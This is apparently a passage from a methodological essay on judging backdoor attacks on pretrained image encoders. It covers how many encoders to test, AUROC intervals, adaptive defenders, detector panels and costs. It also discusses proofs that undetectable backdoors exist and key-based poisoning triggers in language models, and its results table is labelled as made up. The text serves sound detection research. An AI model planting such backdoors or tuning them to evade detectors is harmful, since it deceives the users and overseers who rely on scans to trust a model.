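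Clean images are plentiful, so for detectors that check single images, the paper can report the true positive rate at 1% false positives. For DECREE and Neural Cleanse, it can report the true positive rate at about 3% false positives, the lowest nonzero rate measurable with 30 clean encoders. It should also report AUROC for both groups of detectors.

### How many encoders

If a detector flags none of n independent Haze encoders, the highest detection rate that remains plausible is the p that satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, as in the earlier calculations for DECREE and IPBA. Turning this around gives the number of encoders needed for a chosen claim:

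n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Showing at 95% confidence that a detection rate is below 10% takes 29 backdoored encoders, all missed by the detector (2.996 ÷ 0.105 = 28.4, rounded up). With 28, a detector that catches one in ten would still miss all of them 5.2% of the time, just over the 5% limit.

The last column of the table concerns AUROC. A detector that can't tell Haze encoders from clean ones has a true AUROC of 0.5, but the AUROC measured on a small sample will often differ. With n clean encoders and n Haze encoders, and the two groups independent, the standard error is √((2n + 1) ÷ 12n²), and 95% of results fall within about two standard errors of 0.5.

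| Encoders (n) | Highest detection rate compatible with no detections | Usual range of AUROC for a useless detector |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| 11 | 24% | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 29 | 10% | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.45 to 0.55 |

With 6 encoders, as in the IPBA and INACTIVE papers, an AUROC of 0.8 could be luck. So could one of 0.2.

Testing 29 Haze encoders supports the claim of "below 10%" only if the detector flags none of them. If it flags one, the claim needs 46 encoders, and if it flags two, 61. A team that planned for 29 and got one detection can't drop the flagged encoder. It has to train more encoders or weaken the claim to a rate below about 15%.

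A threshold that flags 5% of clean encoders will also flag about 5% of Haze encoders, even if the detector can't distinguish them from clean ones. Among 30 Haze encoders, the expected number of alarms is then 1.5, and the chance of none is only 21%. Showing that the detection rate is below 10% when it is really 5% takes roughly 180 encoders. The calculation that assumes no detections therefore suits a detector like DECREE at its published threshold, which rarely flags clean encoders. When the threshold is set on clean encoders and allows some false alarms, it is better to compare the detection rate with the false positive rate and to rely on AUROC.

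Independence matters as much as the number. Zhang and colleagues made their three CIFAR-10 encoders from the same clean network, so its quirks could have affected all three scores. Statisticians correct for this with

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of encoders made from each clean one and r is the correlation between their verdicts. Thirty Haze encoders made from three clean ones, with a correlation of 0.5, count as about 5.5. The bound then rises from 10% to 42%. Since nobody can estimate r when every verdict is the same, pre-training each clean encoder separately is the safer choice.

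Testing more images doesn't replace testing more encoders. Running Beatrix on 500 triggered images measures its detection rate on one encoder quite precisely, but gives little information about its detection rate on the next encoder the attacker makes. Repeating a trigger search on the same encoder has the same limit, but is still worth doing because it shows how much of the variation comes from the search itself.

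Splitting the encoders across three tasks also weakens the evidence for each task. If none of a task's ten encoders are detected, the detection rate for that task could still be as high as 26%. The inventors can therefore claim a detection rate below 10% for the mixture of all three tasks, but not for GTSRB alone.

### Letting the defender adapt

So far, the detectors have run more or less as their inventors designed them. Researchers studying adversarial examples argued at length about whether this kind of test is fair. In their field the roles are reversed, and they propose a defence, run existing attacks against it and report that the attacks fail.

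*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a strong defence has to withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. Papers should therefore test a defence against an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If the defenders then change the defence, the attack has to account for the change. The last round is like a test set in machine learning, which loses its value once people tune their system on it.

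*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains why attacks run with default settings are a poor test of a new defence. Researchers tuned those attacks against existing defences, so there is a good chance that they will work badly against a new one for incidental reasons. The standard example is gradient masking, in which a defence distorts the network's gradients. Many attacks follow these gradients to find a harmful change, so the distortion stops the search even though harmful changes still exist.

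Neural Cleanse and DECREE search for a trigger step by step, and the search can stall before it finds an encoder's small trigger. The encoder's DECREE score would then look clean. A test of Haze could run the search with more steps and from several random starts. If the scores drop, the default search had stopped too early.

An adaptive test by an attack's own inventors is only modest evidence, though. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of which had been published with an attempt at adaptive evaluation. No single strategy worked on all of them, and they concluded that such tests can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. In an attack paper, the inventors of Haze would be trying to defeat their own attack, and would have little reason to keep trying after the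 first few failures.

In a test of an attack, the attack stays fixed and the defence adapts. This matches what happens once someone has published a backdoored encoder, because that copy no longer changes, while users can scan it again with every new detector. DRUPE, for example, evaded DECREE in 2024 but failed against DeDe within a year. Detection may still come after the damage is done. Real attackers also adapt, and Chen and colleagues point to earlier work which found that defences for this kind of encoder are often insufficient against adaptive attacks.

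It is fair to give the defender the attack code, even though real attackers don't publish theirs. Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography similarly assumes that the enemy knows how a system works and lacks only the key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, applies it to backdoors by letting the defender know the whole training procedure except the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. This is realistic for a published attack like Haze, since anyone can read the paper. Results against a defender who has the code don't replace results against one who knows nothing, because many users will know nothing. A paper should report results for each level of knowledge it tested.

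| What the defender has | Earlier example | Test on Haze |
|---|---|---|
| A published tool and its default threshold | IPBA's tests | DECREE at 0.1 |
| Clean encoders and images of the same kind | STRIP's threshold, which comes from clean images | New thresholds, with very high scores suspicious as well as very low ones |
| The kind of trigger | DeDe's adjustments for CTRL | More weight for the incoming image in STRIP; narrower bands in Beatrix |
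| The attack's code | MNTD on BadEncoder encoders | A detector trained on the embeddings of home-made Haze images |
| The attacker's own trigger | SSL-Cleanse on GhostEncoder | None, because detection becomes trivial |

Anyone who has the attacker's trigger can add it to a few photographs and see the embeddings cluster. This level of access can still be useful for testing a repair.

A defender who trains a detector on Haze encoders they made themselves has to test it on other Haze encoders, with triggers and targets that were not in the training data. If Haze's inventors use 10 of their 30 clean encoders and everything made from them for tuning, 20 Haze encoders remain for the test. If the detector flags none of them, the upper bound on its detection rate is 14%. The paper should also state how much effort the team put into the adaptation, for instance how many detector settings it tried.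 A statement such as "two people tried for a week" is weaker than a proof, but readers can judge it.

### When any detector can raise the alarm

A user who runs several detectors will probably worry if any of them raises an alarm. Suppose the user has a Haze encoder, scans it with DECREE, builds a classifier for each of the three tasks and scans those with Neural Cleanse. That gives four verdicts on one encoder. If each has a false positive rate of 5% and they are independent, the chance that a clean encoder triggers at least one alarm is

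1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5%

The combined verdict therefore needs its own threshold. To keep the total false positive rate at 5%, each detector could have a rate of at most 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or about 1.3%. Reaching that rate with the ranking rule above takes 78 clean encoders.

The four verdicts are unlikely to be independent, because all three classifiers use the same encoder. The panel's false alarm rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always coincide, to 20%, if they never do. It is better to measure this rate by running the whole panel on the clean encoders and counting how many get at least one alarm.

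Requiring two alarms out of four would lower the false positive rate to 1.4% under independence. But it would miss backdoors that only one scan detects, which a varied panel is meant to catch. DECREE and Neural Cleanse look for different signs, and a backdoor whose target belongs to just one of the three tasks might show up in only one of the four scans.

Attack papers, by contrast, tend to report each detector separately, which can hide how well the panel does as a whole. If four detectors each caught a different quarter of the Haze encoders, a table would list four detection rates of 25%, although the panel had caught every encoder. For attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients* similarly recommends averaging the results of the most successful attack on each image, instead of reporting an average for each attack. An extra attack that fails does the attacker no harm, whereas an extra detector adds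 false alarms. The share of Haze encoders that set off at least one alarm therefore needs to be reported beside the same share for clean encoders. Even if Haze were perfectly hidden, about 5.6 of 30 Haze encoders would set off an alarm in this example.

Alarms about encoders and alarms about images should be counted separately. DECREE checks an encoder once, so it can raise only one false alarm per encoder, while Beatrix checks images and can raise false alarms every day the system runs.

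### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are made up to show what Haze's inventors might find with their 30 encoders of each kind, using the Neural Cleanse result for the task that contains the attacker's class. On the same encoders, Haze succeeded on 96% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

| Detector | Threshold | Clean flagged | BadEncoder flagged | Haze flagged | AUROC, Haze against clean |
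|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Published, 0.1 | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.28 |
| Neural Cleanse | Published, 2 | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0.53 |
| Beatrix | 1% of clean images | 1% of images | 97% of images | 2% of images | 0.58 |
| DEFUSE | 1% of clean images | 1% of images | 60% of images | 56% of images | 0.96 |

DECREE caught every BadEncoder encoder, so it was working, but it flagged no Haze encoder. Haze's inventors can claim that DECREE's detection rate on Haze is below 10% at the published threshold, but not that its scores fail to separate Haze encoders from clean ones. The AUROC of 0.28 is outside the range that a useless detector would usually give, and it means that Haze encoders tend to score higher than clean ones. A defender with clean encoders for comparison could look for high scores.

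The Neural Cleanse row gives no evidence that Haze is stealthy. The detector flagged 8 white-square backdoors and 5 clean encoders, so in this setting it can hardly find the backdoors it should catch. Without these two controls, the fact that 24 of 30 Haze encoders passed Neural Cleanse would have looked like a success for the attack.

Haze's best result is against Beatrix, which detected nearly all the images with white squares but almost none of the Haze images at the same false positive rate. Adding a control with a faint trigger, such as CTRL's on GTSRB, would show whether Beatrix misses Haze in particular or faint triggers in general.

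DEFUSE detected 56% of the Haze images at 1% false positives and did about as well on the white squares, so the claim that Haze "evades existing defences" is false. The paper could instead say that Haze evades DECREE and Beatrix at these settings, and report the DEFUSE result. With this narrower claim, the attack would still interest anyone who relies on the older detectors.

The inventors should then release the encoders, the raw scores and the code, so that others can do the adapting. Abad and colleagues found that about 80% of defence papers come with code, so releasing it is already common practice for defences. Here the encoders matter more than the code. The raw scores would let readers settle questions like the one INACTIVE's Beatrix result left open.

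### What it costs

On Feng and colleagues' hardware, training a downstream classifier took 60 minutes for SVHN, 37 for GTSRB and 15 for STL-10. Adding the scan times given earlier brings the total to about 2.3 hours per encoder, or 8.6 days for 90 encoders on one machine. Abad and colleagues used about 78% of their computing credits on the experiments they reported and the rest on preparation and failed runs. A similar overhead here would raise the estimate from 8.6 days to 11.

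Pre-training the 30 clean encoders is likely to take more compute time than all the scans. At 48 hours each, the time quoted earlier for a backdoored encoder, it would take 60 days on one machine, although small CIFAR-10 encoders should be quicker. Research groups could share the work by building a public pool of clean encoders for use in every later attack paper. Abad and colleagues suggest a similar public list of baseline results for defences, so that each team doesn't have to rerun the same comparisons. They also found that only about 5% of the papers they reviewed reported run times, which makes it hard to estimate compute time for most detectors.

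A smaller version of the evaluation is still worthwhile. It would use 11 clean encoders, one Haze encoder and one BadEncoder encoder made from each, and only the STL-10 task. The classifiers and Neural Cleanse scans would take about 10.5 hours and the DECREE scans 9 minutes. Adding Beatrix takes little extra time. If a detector flags none of the 11 encoders from an attack, the upper bound on its detection rate is 24%, compared with 10% in the full version, and the result covers only one task.

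A team that has to cut further should drop encoders and tasks before controls. Running a clean encoder and a BadEncoder encoder through the same code as a single Haze encoder can still reveal a broken detector or a threshold that doesn't suit the model. The team could then conclude only that a detector missed this one encoder. Testing thirty Haze encoders without controls would take far more work and leave readers unable to interpret the scores.

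No research group is going to pre-train even 11 models the size of CLIP. The closest substitute is public encoders from different organisations, trained on different data, though only a handful may share the same architecture. Fine-tuned copies of one of them can fill out the sample, but they should count for less, as in the effective-number calculation.

### Backdoors that no panel could find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain classifiers can contain backdoors that no efficient detector can find. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one that an honest trainer would have produced, and they distinguish two strengths of this guarantee.

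In the black-box version, the detector can only send inputs and read the answers. They show that an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key. Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models disagree.

In the white-box version, the detector can see everything, including the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this version for two simple kinds of model, classifiers trained on random Fourier features (fixed random transformations of the input) and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. For the random-features model, distinguishing the backdoored model from an honestly trained one would require solving lattice problems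 that cryptographers believe are intractable.

No panel, however large, can therefore certify that an arbitrary model is clean. Goldwasser and colleagues reach the same conclusion for classifiers from untrusted trainers and discuss alternatives to detection. The user can supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the trainer followed the procedure, though the proof takes much more computation than the training. Fine-tuning may not help, since the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding noise to every input works if the user knows how large the trigger's changes can be, but an attacker who knows the noise in advance can prepare for it.

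The theorems do not show that Haze, INACTIVE or any other attack in the table is undetectable. Those attacks come without a proof, and most of them leave a measurable cluster of triggered embeddings. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning can't achieve white-box undetectability, because statistical checks on a network's internal features tend to reveal it. They also complain that researchers use "undetectable" loosely, which leads to a cat-and-mouse game of competing claims. Their own definition concerns telling two models apart, so it does not rule out recognising a triggered image when it arrives, for example because a picture of a ship has a truck-like embedding.

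Kaneko's result covers backdoors that the attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training data. The training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko tried two trigger rules that depended on a secret key. With the easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level.

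This is encouraging for adaptive testing, because a defender who has an attack's code can generate as many labelled examples as they like. It is less useful to an ordinary user, because access to the weights does not by itself provide any triggered examples. Kaneko's theorem is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It does not cover an attacker who can also tamper with the weights or the random numbers, and whoever trains and publishes an encoder can do both.
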